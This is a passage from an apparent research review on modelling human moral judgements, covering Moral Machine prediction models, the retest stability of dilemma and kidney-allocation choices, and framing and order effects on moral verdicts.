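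Comparing the two models was more useful. One of the worst mismatches in the earlier analysis was a choice between a man and a cat. The fitted model predicted that 31% of people would save the man and the network predicted 73%, while 69% did. In the fitted model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally had together outweighed the difference between a man and a cat. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that people should be saved over animals, and other mismatches led them to add one favouring the young over the old. The survey's designers had built both contrasts into the scenarios, along with four others (such as larger against smaller groups), without telling respondents. An automatic search that started with every combination of two or three inputs never got above 75.9%, because rules like these depend on the whole make-up of both groups.

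The new rules also change what the other weights mean. In the final model, a man's own weight is 0.339 and a dog's is 0.333. The preference for people over animals comes almost entirely from the separate rule, which has a weight of 1.034, so a reader who ranked moral worth by the characters' weights alone would wrongly conclude that people value dogs about as highly as they value men.

The method can miss errors that the network and the simple model make in the same direction, because the gap between their predictions is then small. The network could also smooth away a real but unusual judgement, which is one reason Agrawal and colleagues tested their discoveries on new people.

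### Three effects tested in new experiments

The researchers registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each participant judged 28 dilemmas, including five attention checks.

The first prediction was that people choosing between saving a human and a dog would be less willing to save the human if he was a criminal. The final model included an exception for criminals because the rule favouring people over animals overestimated how often respondents would save criminals. In the experiment, participants saved the criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult man in the same position. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

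When the car was heading for a criminal who was crossing illegally, 37% of Moral Machine respondents saved him rather than the dog, compared with 63% of the paid participants. A model fitted to the website's data would therefore have predicted the wrong majority for the criminal among the paid participants. For an ordinary man, the figures were 66% and 81%. The gap between the criminal and the ordinary man differed less between the two groups than the percentages themselves did. The groups differed in who took part and which dilemmas they saw, and perhaps in how seriously they took the task. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, questions whether people who play through a game-like website take its dilemmas seriously, or keep concentrating once they are bored.

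Another prediction concerned children who cross illegally. Adding an adult to both sides makes no difference to a weighted sum, because the two adults cancel out. But in the Moral Machine data, when the car was heading for a boy crossing illegally, 64% of respondents saved him over an old man, and only 52% did so when each side also included an adult. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break the rules alone, but not when an adult is with them. In the experiment, three of the four differences they had predicted were significant, and so was one of eight they had expected not to be. However, the percentages in their supplement contradict the text, because they show the children's side being saved more often when an adult was present. Either two column headings are swapped or the effect reversed, so this result needs checking.

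The last effect involves crossings without a signal. Respondents tend to favour an athlete over a large person. When the car is heading for the athlete and there is no signal, people save him at a rate about halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossings. When it is heading for the large person and there is no signal, they treat him almost as if he were crossing illegally. The same asymmetry appeared between women and men, and all eight registered predictions about it were correct. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that people interpret the missing signal in favour of whomever they already want to save.

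### How far to trust the 80.4%

The upper bound comes from a lookup table that predicts the majority answer to each dilemma. The bound is probably too high, because the researchers scored the table against the same answers they used to build it. For example, a dilemma that only one person answered counts as a perfect prediction. The survey contains millions of different dilemmas, so the error could be large if many of them had only a few answers.

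Agrawal and colleagues could not test the table on new dilemmas, as they did the models, because it has no rows for them. They would have needed to hold back some of the respondents to each dilemma and predict their answers from the rest. Without that test, the ceiling for a model given only the dilemma probably lies somewhere between 76.8%, which the network reached, and 80.4%. If so, the network is between 88% and 100% complete, and the hybrid between 84% and 96%.

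A recent reanalysis suggests that there isn't much accuracy left to gain. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) on Moral Machine answers from people who had also completed the site's survey. On 1.7 million scenarios kept out of training, their chosen model reached 77.1% accuracy, and the four versions they compared ranged from 76.5% to 77.5%. They used a different subset of the data, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with those from 2019, but a newer type of network seems to have reached about the same level. This is weaker evidence than a direct estimate of the ceiling, because networks given much the same description of a dilemma may all miss the same patterns.

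Even a perfect estimate of this bound would apply only to models that have no information about who is answering. Some of the remaining 20 points probably come from stable disagreement between people, so a model with data on individuals might exceed 80.4%.

### Weights for each respondent

The obstacle is that most respondents give too few answers. Thirteen choices can't determine twenty separate utilities. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used two devices to get round this. They described the characters by 18 shared features, such as *young*, *female* or *doctor*, so that a choice involving a female doctor also provides information about other women and other doctors. They then assumed that each respondent's weights vary around the average of a group:

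$$w_{\text{person}} \sim \text{Normal}(w_{\text{group}},\ \Sigma_{\text{group}})$$

The matrix Σ describes how much people in the group differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. Someone who puts a high value on infants probably also puts a high value on pregnant women. Because the model is hierarchical, it moves a respondent's estimated weights away from the group average only as far as their answers justify. Suppose the group's average weight for youth is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between people. One respondent's answers alone give a weight of 2.0, with a standard error of 1.0. Weighting the two figures by their precision gives an estimate of (4 × 1.0 + 1 × 2.0) / 5 = 1.2.

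Kim and colleagues compared this hierarchical model with three simpler ones, using respondents drawn from a pool of ten thousand. They fitted each model to a respondent's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The hierarchical model predicted better than models that gave everyone the same weights, so some of what the lookup table treats as noise is consistent disagreement between people. It also predicted better than a model that fitted each respondent's weights separately and ignored the group. Its advantage over that model grew with the number of respondents, because it could use other people's answers to help predict each person's.

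All 13 answers came from the same session, however, so the model would treat a harsh mood as part of a person's moral outlook. The experiment therefore can't distinguish lasting convictions from passing attitudes.

Response times may help explain the model's remaining errors. In 22,451 judgements by 1,727 Americans, Kim and colleagues found that people took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted probability was closer to 50%. Kim and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that respondents were nearly indifferent between the two options. If so, many of the model's errors occur in close calls, and extra facts about the scenario might not eliminate them. But people may also take longer over some dilemmas because there is more to read.

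*Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) uses a simulation to isolate the effect of close decisions. The simulated respondents had known weights and chose at random, with the probabilities those weights implied. A model given each respondent's exact weights still could not predict every answer, but it was right every time when respondents always chose the option they valued more. Wiedeman and colleagues also tried to personalise a neural network with eight answers from each individual, which made no significant difference. A flexible network evidently can't learn much about a person from one session, whereas a hierarchical model can also use assumptions about the group.

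Sivill refitted the model of Kim and colleagues to choices from a virtual-driving experiment, where it reached 82% accuracy. The model improved when Sivill made weaker assumptions about how closely people cluster around the group average. Adding participants' answers to general questions, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others, raised the accuracy to 85.5%, although the result varied a lot depending on how the data were divided. These figures can't be compared with the 76.8%, because the driving task used different dilemmas with only six kinds of potential victim. Sivill also applied the model to a more varied set of twenty dilemmas, including ones about coma patients and bear attacks. Choosing features is easy in the Moral Machine because its designers built the scenarios out of them, but Sivill had to invent features that would describe all twenty dilemmas.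 Accuracy rose with up to seven features and then fell. With eleven, the fitting procedure did not converge.

### Weights for each country

The group in a hierarchical model can also be a country. *The Moral Machine experiment* found that countries fall into three broad clusters, and that the differences between them are related to their institutions and cultural traditions. Knowing someone's country improves predictions of the share of people who choose each answer, but it makes predictions of individual answers more accurate only for dilemmas where the majority answer differs between countries. If 70% of people in one country and 60% in another would save the younger person, the best prediction for everyone in both countries is that they would save the younger person.

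*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a separate set of 24 weights to each of 137 countries. It excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those where the model is right less than half the time on the data used to fit it. It then treats each country as a single voter that always picks the option with the higher weighted score. This simplifies the paper's study of how countries might reach a collective decision, but it removes the disagreement within each country and the inconsistency of individuals.

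*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) starts from individuals instead, and summarises 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each, in a single model that can choose between any set of options. On artificial data, the summary could be checked against the choice that the simulated voters would have made together. This check was not possible for the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million respondents would collectively choose in a new dilemma. Even a perfect match would only reproduce the respondents' preferences, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that such preferences are facts about people, not reasons why a choice is right.

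## Asking the same person the same question again

Researchers can't separate a person's convictions from a passing mood using answers from a single session, like those of Moral Machine visitors. They have to ask the same person the same question on different days. A person's stability is how often they give the same answer, and it limits how well any model can predict them.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, give a further reason to measure how stable a person's moral judgements are. If someone calls an act right one week and wrong the next, and nothing about the act or its circumstances has changed, at least one of the two judgements is mistaken.

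### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Researchers asked people recruited online to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, and asked them again six to eight days later. Participants rated whether a character should do something that would kill one person and save several, from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), where 4 meant "neither". The second time, the characters had new names, which made the stories harder to recognise. After excluding people who failed an attention check, the researchers had two sets of ratings from 288 people.

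| Act | Correlation between the two ratings | Rating changed | Rating crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lure a shark away from five swimmers and towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Kill a patient in surgery to get organs for five others | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
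| Kill one hostage so that a guard will help the rest escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people in hiding | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of the ratings changed, but only 14% went from "should" to "should not" or the other way. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint, and the rest of those that changed became stronger or weaker without changing sides. The reversals averaged 3.6 points on a scale that spans six points, so they were not just small steps across the middle.

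The correlation and the share of changed answers measure different things. The surgeon case had the fewest changes but the second-lowest correlation. A correlation depends on how much people differ from each other as well as on how much each person's answer changes. If nearly everyone thinks the surgeon should not kill the patient, people's answers differ little, and a few large reversals can lower the correlation a lot. A correlation is also unaffected when everyone's answer shifts by the same amount. If all 288 people had rated an act one point higher the second time, every answer would have changed and the correlation would have been 1.

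Among people who have judged the same dilemma, a single rating has a reliability of 0.66. Even a model that predicted everyone's settled view perfectly would therefore correlate with their next ratings at only about √0.66, or 0.81.

The reversals seem to have been spread across many participants rather than produced mostly by a few careless ones. Most people who reversed did so on only one or two dilemmas. Of all participants, 46% never reversed, 33% did so once, 16% twice and 5% more often. These figures are close to the roughly 40%, 40%, 16% and 4% expected if everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma.

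### Did they change their minds for a reason?

Someone who changes their verdict after hearing a good argument isn't being inconsistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back after another week to test in three ways whether this had happened, and 241 of them gave usable answers.

They first checked whether changes lasted, assuming that a reasoned change of mind usually would. People who had reversed their answer to a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing again between the second and third. The researchers concluded that changes did not generally persist, which is a stronger claim than the figure supports. Combined with the overall reversal rates of 14% and 12%, the figure implies that roughly a third of the people who had already reversed did so again, while about one in eleven of the others reversed. These proportions are approximate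 because the odds come from a model that also allows for differences between people and between dilemmas. Someone who answers at random with fixed odds would go back after half of their changes, whatever those odds are, or slightly less often if they sometimes choose the midpoint. The result suggests that particular people were unsettled about particular dilemmas, but some changes may have lasted, since a third is less than half.

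The next question was which participants changed their ratings. Participants filled in questionnaires on how open they were to evidence against their own views and how much they enjoyed thinking, and solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers. None of these scores predicted whether a rating would change. Two were weakly related to reversals, one to more of them and the other to fewer. The questionnaire on enjoying thinking was not very reliable.

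Finally, the researchers asked participants whether they had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas after thinking about them or discussing them outside the study. The 16% who said they had changed their mind about at least one accounted for 17% of the changed ratings between the first two sessions and 19% of the reversals, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. Such self-reports are often inaccurate, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge, but together the tests give little support to the idea that reasons explain most of the changes.

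Growing confidence doesn't explain the changes either. If people had become surer of their views, ratings that changed but stayed on the same side of the scale should have moved towards its ends, but only 45% did.

Ratings were somewhat more stable between the second and third sessions, with an average correlation of 0.74. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis from the same project, reports a correlation of 0.67 between the first and second sessions for just the 241 people who stayed to the end, so the increase wasn't due to less consistent people dropping out. These people may have been settling on a view, or they may have begun to remember their answers.

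### Other questions and longer gaps

Retest figures for general moral statements are not clearly higher than those for sacrificial dilemmas, even though dilemmas set one moral concern against another and so might make people waver more. Luttrell and Togans note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (2020) that attitudes people see as moral tend to survive a direct challenge.

People taking the Moral Foundations Questionnaire rate how far they agree with statements, for example that it is morally wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire has a similar format and covers duties to family, group and others. Rehren compiled the results, given here as ranges across the areas of morality each questionnaire covers.

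| Questions | People | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations, scores averaged over several statements | 123 students | 37 days | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Moral Foundations, averaged scores | 137 | 1 month | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| Morality-as-Cooperation, averaged scores | 137 | 1 month | 0.66 to 0.87 |
| Moral Foundations, single statements | 127 | 2.5 years | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Moral Foundations, single statements | the same 127 | 1 year | 0.73 to 0.83 |

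Over the 2.5 years, between 13% and 20% of answers to single statements reversed, depending on the area, which is about as many as in the dilemmas after a week. This suggests that much of the variation in people's answers is already there within days. If moral views mainly drifted over time, a gap more than a hundred times as long should have produced many more reversals. The comparison is loose, since the people and the questions were different.

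The closest precedent for the dilemma study is *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), in which 122 adults judged dilemmas in two sessions. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, the sessions were at least eight days apart, participants gave yes-or-no verdicts on five dilemmas, and the correlation between sessions was also 0.66. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2017 one is based on each person's average over the five dilemmas. Averaging removes some chance variation, so the single verdicts were probably less stable than 0.66 suggests.

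The earlier study reaches the much more reassuring conclusion that people's judgements are robustly consistent. Both conclusions can be right because they concern different things. People who endorse more sacrifices than others in one session tend to do so in the next, and combining many judgements makes this ranking very stable. But when predicting one person's answer to one dilemma, a researcher can't average the variation away.

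### The same kidney choice up to twenty times

Measuring how much a person wavers takes more than two answers, so Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated six of the pairs in every session. In their second study, each of the six appeared twice per session, so one person could judge the same pair twenty times. They varied which patient was on the left and the order of the facts. They analysed everyone who gave at least 300 answers: 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

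Stability here means the share of times a person chose the patient they picked more often in a given pair, so it cannot fall below 50%. In the second study, stability averaged 99% or more on each of three easy pairs, where almost everyone preferred the same patient. Three hard pairs divided the participants. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years, had one elderly dependant, was underweight and could work 20 hours a week after the transplant. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three years, had no elderly dependants, was obese and could work 40 hours a week.

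| Hard pair | Share of answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 63% | 85.8% |
| Second (described above) | 53% | 86.4% |
| Third | 72% | 87.9% |

A model that receives only the second pair can be right at most 53% of the time. If it also receives each person's usual choice of patient, that maximum rises to about 86%. Most of the disagreement about this pair was therefore between people with fairly settled preferences.

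Take one person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time. No model can predict their next answer with more than 86% accuracy unless it knows something about the occasion. Two of their answers will agree less often than that:

$$0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.76$$

The first term is the chance that both answers are the usual one, and the second is the chance that both are the other one. So this person would change their answer between two sessions about 24% of the time, although a model could predict 86% of their answers.

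This matters when comparing the kidney choices with the dilemmas. In the dilemmas, 14% of ratings reversed from one session to the next. Someone who changes sides that often gives their usual answer about 92% of the time, if we ignore the midpoint. The 14% instability on the hard kidney pairs is the share of answers that differed from the person's usual one, so people wavered more on those pairs than on the dilemmas.

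The 86% average also combines very different people. On each hard pair, between 15 and 23 participants gave the same answer every time, while a few were close to an even split. The measure slightly overstates the stability of those who waver most, because their "usual" answer is whichever one they gave more often. Someone who answered by tossing a coin twenty times would score 59% on average, rather than 50%.

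*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with eight facts about each patient and 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six repeated pairs, so the earlier result was evidently not limited to a small sample.

### Close calls

In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants judging the hard pairs took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds when they kept to it. If carelessness caused the instability, the unusual answers should have been the quicker ones. Misclicks can't have been common either, because a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

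The number of facts to compare didn't seem to matter much either. One easy pair differed in all five facts, as did all three hard pairs, and its stability was still 99%, though four of its facts favoured the same patient.

A better predictor was how close the choice was for the person making it. The researchers fitted weights to each participant's answers, used them to score both patients, and measured the gap between the scores. On the hard pairs, people with a larger gap gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43).

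Some of this correlation could be circular. Boerstler and colleagues fitted the weights to all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs, so a person who kept switching between two patients would have pulled those patients' scores closer together. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by fitting the weights only to the other pairs, and still found that people were less stable on closer choices. But in their measure, erratic people get smaller weights, which make all of their choices look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided that problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Neither weakness affects both studies, so the relationship is probably real.

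The larger experiment also provides evidence that doesn't depend on fitted weights. In two of its repeated pairs, one fact favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In the other four, equal numbers of facts favoured each patient, and answers to these were significantly less stable.

Close calls would also explain the pattern in the sacrificial dilemmas, where many people reversed their answers, but a given person tended to do so repeatedly on the same dilemma. Each person may find a few dilemmas nearly balanced, and these may differ between people.

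People who change their answers aren't necessarily confused, though the choice matters to the patients. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who regards two patients as equally deserving can pick either of them on different days without any change in priorities.

Close calls cause a further difficulty for anyone fitting a model, because they are also the most informative cases. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many extra years of life a participant would trade against one dependant. If the participant prefers a patient with 20 extra years, that shows only that 20 years are enough to outweigh the dependant. To find the balance point, the researcher has to offer pairs close to it, and the participant's answers to those pairs are the least stable.

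### Comparing models from separate sessions

Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people's overall priorities change, not only their answers to the repeated pairs. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5,760,000 pairs that the second study's facts could produce. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. For comparison, they simulated the list-following decision-maker described earlier, this time with waiting time at the top of the list.

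| Models compared | Answers used to train each model | Average agreement | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same participant | one session | 79.6% | 62.8% to 89.6% |
| Two different participants | all sessions | 73.4% | 49.8% to 96.1% |
| Two sessions of the simulated rule-follower | one session | 88.6% | 82.2% to 90.6% |

The rule-follower always applied the same rule, yet predictions from models of its separate sessions differed on 11.4% of pairs, because about 60 answers are too few to recover even a simple rule exactly. For the real participants, predictions differed on 20.4% of pairs, so this estimation error could account for more than half of the difference between their sessions.

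Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that participants changed how they decided from session to session, but wavering over close calls could also explain it. A person who wavers in this way, even with priorities that never change, will produce answers that are harder to learn from than the rule-follower's, so models of that person's sessions would agree less than 88.6% of the time. To test for changing priorities, the researchers would have needed to simulate someone with fixed weights who departs from their usual answers about as often as the participants did.

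They were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with others. The true gap is probably larger. The models of different people had up to ten times as many answers to learn from, so they had less estimation error and agreed more. Many of the millions of pairs must also have been easy ones on which most people choose alike. On the second hard pair, by contrast, two answers agree about half the time if they come from different people, and about three quarters of the time or more if they come from the same person.

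The larger experiment offers some evidence of real change. Keswani and colleagues found that models from two sessions agreed slightly less the more time had passed between them, with a correlation of −0.12. If people were only wavering, with the same odds of each answer every time, agreement would not decline with time. But the correlation is weak, and the sessions covered little more than a week.

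Keswani and colleagues also found that people with stable answers came to rely more heavily on the fact that mattered most to them. This could reflect fatigue, or people working out what they really think, and the researchers concede that they can't tell which from choices alone. The least stable participants appeared to keep changing the importance they gave to each fact. That finding is less secure because the measure adds up the changes from every session, so it can only rise, even if every change is due to estimation error.

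Whatever its cause, instability makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. They compared 153 people whose answers and session models were both less stable than the median with 147 people who were more stable on both measures. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. For that group, a network trained on one session also usually became less accurate over time. A single model trained on everyone's pooled answers made more errors than the personal models in every group.

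### How far the figures can be trusted

These experiments may overestimate how stable people's answers are. Participants might have remembered their earlier answers despite new names and reshuffled facts, and people who see hundreds of similar pairs may adopt a rule of thumb just to get through them. People who keep coming back are probably also more conscientious than those who drop out. In the larger kidney experiment, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five.

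It could also be too low. The participants were members of the public answering online, with nothing at stake, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss the objection that people take such tasks less seriously than real decisions. Doctors who allocate kidneys, or patients waiting for one, might be more consistent, but none of these experiments tested them.

The experiments also recorded little about the circumstances in which people answered. A participant might have been more tired in one session than in another, or might have answered alone once and in company the next time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that researchers should record such circumstances and check whether they predict changes in people's answers. In the kidney experiments, the researchers also moved the patients and the facts around each time, so some people may have been responding to the layout of the page.

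## Changing the wording, the order or the form of the question

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people sometimes judge the same case differently from one week to the next, even when the question is identical. People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how a case is presented rather than by its facts.

The standard example is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagined a disease that would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group read that Programme A would save 200 people, while Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under Programme C, while Programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would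 die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. A and C have the same outcome, and so do B and D. Yet 72% of the first group chose A, and only 22% of the second group chose C.

A model of these choices needs the wording as an input. If half the participants see each version, 47% choose the certain programme overall, so a model without the wording can be right at most 53% of the time. A model with the wording can be right 75% of the time by predicting the certain programme for people who read about lives saved and the gamble for people who read about deaths.

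### How large the effect usually is

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same options both positively (lives saved, for example) and negatively (lives lost). To put the results on one scale, they used Cohen's d, the difference between the average answers under the two descriptions, divided by the standard deviation of the answers:

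$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{positive}} - \text{mean}_{\text{negative}}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

In experiments that showed each description to a different group, the pooled effect was 0.50. That figure is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish large effects. The small experiments in the collection mostly reported large effects, and many results were right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this bias by adding 93 hypothetical results, enough to make the pattern of results symmetrical, which reduced the effect to 0.22.

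If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, the two figures mean the following.

| | d = 0.50 | d = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the two groups' answers | 80% | 91% |
| Chance that a random person from the positive group favours the certain option more than a random person from the negative group | 64% | 56% |
| Share of the variance in answers that the frame explains | 6% | 1% |
| Share choosing an option under each frame, if people split evenly overall | 60% and 40% | 54% and 46% |

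For a typical scenario, knowing the frame would raise the maximum possible accuracy from 50% to at most 60%, and perhaps only to 54%. The original disease experiment is an extreme case, with an effect size (d) of at least 1.2.

The true effects also vary widely around the pooled figure, and McDonald and colleagues' estimate of that variation implies that most lie between about −0.1 and 1.1. The correction is uncertain too, because it treats the lopsided pattern as a sign of missing studies, but small experiments may have used scenarios with stronger effects. About 85% of the effect sizes come from the disease problem or modified versions of it, so there is much less evidence about other moral scenarios than the number of participants suggests. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, a preprint with 1,040 participants, found no significant difference in people's choices between framings of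 the trolley dilemma.

### How many people change their answers

Most of these experiments show how far the average moves, but not how many individuals would answer differently under the other wording. In the disease problem, the share choosing the certain programme fell from 72% under the "saved" wording to 22% under the "die" wording. If everyone who chose it under the "die" wording would also have chosen it under the "saved" wording, 50% of people would change their answer. But the figures are also consistent with 94% changing, if 72% would choose it only under the "saved" wording and a different 22% only under the "die" wording.

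In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014), the philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton made the more optimistic assumption and estimated that frames leave about 80% of judgements unaffected. One of the experiments she used concerns a man who lies to sell a defective car. When participants read first about a lie to a stranger and last about a lie to a friend, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend. When they read the stories in the opposite order, 66% did. She took the difference to mean that 22% of the judgements depended on the order and 78% did not. She reached the 80% figure by averaging about thirty significant effects.

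McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups doesn't measure how likely a frame is to determine a randomly chosen person's judgement. Suppose 60% of people call an act right under one frame and 40% do under another. Between 20% and 100% of them might change their answer, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For any one effect, Demaree-Cotton's method gives the largest share of judgements that could be unaffected, not an estimate of how many are. On the other hand, her average leaves out comparisons that found no significant effect.

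Even if the 20% figure is correct, it could describe two different populations. Everyone might have a one-in-five chance of following the frame each time, or a fifth of people might always follow it and the rest never. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities. A single survey couldn't distinguish between them for the kidney respondents either.

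Researchers can find out more by showing both frames to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles that had tested positive and negative wording in this way, with a pooled effect of 0.67. This looks larger than the 0.50 for separate groups, but the two figures have different denominators. The effect within people is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which is small when a person's two answers tend to be similar:

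$$d_{\text{within}} = \frac{d_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

Here r is the correlation between the two answers. It averaged 0.66 in the sacrificial dilemmas that people judged twice, a week apart. At that value, an effect of 0.67 within people corresponds to a gap of about 0.55 between groups, so the two designs give roughly the same result.

Counting the people who change their answer between frames still overstates the effect of framing on individuals, because some of them would have changed it anyway. The experiment needs a comparison group that sees the same frame twice. If 14% of that group reversed their answer, and 25% of those who saw both frames did, the frame could account for only the extra 11 points.

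### The order of the cases

Judging one case can affect how people judge the next. In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, which Demaree-Cotton includes in her survey, 94% of participants found it acceptable to switch the trolley to a side track when they judged that case first. Only 78% did when they had first judged whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The order made little difference to the share who accepted pushing the man (46% and 48%).

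*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of such experiments, describes order effects as asymmetric, since an earlier case can make people stricter about a later one but not more lenient. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) also saw a systematic pattern in previous results and tested it with five trolley cases in *Order effects in moral judgment*. When the cases ran from the most acceptable to the least, 32% of participants said the agent should not switch the trolley, compared with 68% when the order was reversed. For pushing the man, the figures were 76% and 80%. Only 25 people saw each order, so the exact sizes of these differences are unreliable.

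According to the review, order affects borderline cases most. That would fit with the evidence that people waver over close calls, but an even split in a group doesn't necessarily mean that its members find the case close. In the 2008 experiment, opinion about pushing the man in the footbridge case was almost evenly split, yet the order made no difference. Many people on each side may have had settled views.

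One explanation for the ratchet is that people want to be consistent. Someone who has just refused to push one man to save five may feel obliged to refuse to sacrifice one person by switching the trolley. Participants who considered the two cases together in a study by Barak Corren and colleagues (2016) tended to give the same verdict on both, whereas people who judge the cases separately mostly approve of switching and disapprove of pushing.

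Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) concluded that even a high level of academic expertise does not reduce order effects or framing effects in the types of scenario they tested. Their 2012 study compared philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Some questions contrasted harmful acts with harmful omissions, such as taking oxygen from someone versus not giving it to them. The table shows the share of each group who considered the act and the omission equally good or bad, using percentages that Demaree-Cotton compiled.

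| Group | Oxygen case, act first | Oxygen case, omission first | Vest case, act first | Vest case, omission first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 21% | 37% | 44% | 33% |
| Academics in other fields | 18% | 34% | 42% | 23% |
| Philosophers | 17% | 29% | 38% | 25% |
| Philosophers with a PhD in ethics | 20% | 29% | 38% | 17% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for ethicists in the oxygen case. The order of the earlier cases also affected which general principle the philosophers endorsed. Among those who first judged cases in which a death was a side effect of saving others, 62% agreed that killing someone as a means of saving several people is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Among those who first judged cases in which the killing was the means, 46% agreed. Academics in other fields showed no significant difference on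 this question. Collecting judgements from experts instead of the public would therefore not remove order effects.

### Verdict words, choosing and matching

Changing the word used for the verdict makes less difference. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) asked 740 people how far they agreed that the behaviour in each of 15 stories was wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy. Each participant saw only one of these words, and half saw it with "morally" in front. On a nine-point scale where higher numbers meant stronger disapproval, the averages were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" lowered the average from 5.76 to 5.57.

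Wording had a larger effect on stories about disgusting eating habits, which people rated 4.09 without "morally" and 3.37 with it. This makes sense, because eating sloppily can be wrong as a matter of manners without being morally wrong. Wording did not move the average across the midpoint in these stories or in the ones about victimless taboos. The order of the trolley cases had a larger effect than any change in wording. People rated the killings 3.73 when switching the trolley was the first case they judged, and 4.90 when it was the last.

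These results are compatible with Malle's argument that wrongness and blame are different kinds of judgement. Two questions can have similar average answers even when people use different information to answer them.

The form of a question can affect moral judgements more than its wording. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of asking people to rank two killings. One person kills someone directly and violently to save 100 others, and another kills someone indirectly to save five. Participants in the choice task said which act was more morally right. In the matching task, one of the two numbers was left blank, and participants filled in the number that would make the acts equally right. For example, if a participant answers that the direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as right as the indirect killing that saves five, this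 implies that the direct killing is more right when it saves 100.

*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, a poster on the same project, reports that participants preferred the direct killing in 60% of pairs when they chose, whereas their answers in the matching task implied that preference in 92%. A majority favoured the direct killing either way, but many individual rankings must have reversed. The researchers confirmed this with 134 students who did both kinds of task about two weeks apart. They favoured the direct killing in 53% of pairs when they chose or gave ratings, and in 86% when they matched, so the ranking must have reversed in at least a third of the pairs.

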